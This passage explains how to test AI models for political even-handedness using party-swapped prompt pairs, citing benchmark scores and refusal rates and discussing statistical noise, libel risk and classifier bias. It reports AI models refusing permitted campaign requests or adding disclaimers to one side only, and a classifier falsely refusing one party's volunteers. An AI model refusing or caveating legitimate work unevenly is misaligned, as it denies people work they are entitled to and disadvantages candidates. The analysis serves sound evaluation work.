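In an election, errors that fall mainly on one side can affect the contest. A simple check is to send the assistant the same request twice, changing only the party, and compare the answers. If it writes a leaflet attacking a Democrat's record on taxes, it should write one attacking a Republican's. This check works without knowing what the user intends, because the right answer should be the same for both parties.

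Anthropic's test of even-handedness works in a similar way. It has 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing political viewpoints, covering 150 topics and tasks such as persuasive essays and humorous stories. In April, Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. By September, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without the app's standing instructions, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. It refused 2.1% of the prompts, while Mythos 5 refused 5.1%. Opus 5.5 was slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

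The test covers more than refusals. Opus 4.8 was more likely than Opus 5 to give one side a fuller essay or to attach disclaimers to only one of a pair. This could hurt a campaign even if its requests are never refused, because a leaflet full of caveats is of little use. However, a Claude model scores the responses and may overlook a slant it shares with the model it is judging. Reviewers from both parties could check a sample.

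A party-swap test needs many pairs of requests because assistants can be inconsistent for reasons unrelated to party. Gondil found that GPT-5.2 behaved consistently on only 75% of requests when the wording changed but the meaning did not. Suppose a researcher tests 300 pairs on an assistant that refuses 5% of requests at random, whichever party they name. The assistant will refuse only one of the two requests in about 28 pairs, and each party will be the one refused in about half of those. The mismatches would be evidence of bias only if they fell mostly on one party, for example by 24 to 4.

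The two requests must also differ only in which candidate or party they name. A leaflet about a candidate's fraud conviction is accurate only if she has one, so swapping in the name of an opponent who has none would make it libellous. Using invented candidates with identical records avoids this problem. An assistant that forged notices for both parties, or refused leaflets to both, would still pass, so the check has to be used alongside tests of whether the answers are right.

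If most of the false polling notices a company has caught were aimed at Democrats, its classifier may learn to treat a Republican slogan as a warning sign. The pattern might only reflect where investigators looked, as critics complained when prosecutors charged Douglass Mackey but not Kristina Wong. Even if the pattern is real, the company should not use it, because the extra false refusals would fall on honest Republican volunteers, who are not responsible for what other people did, and would put their candidates at a disadvantage. Ignoring the slogan would probably let through very little misuse, because a wrong date or a forged letterhead is much better evidence than a party's name.
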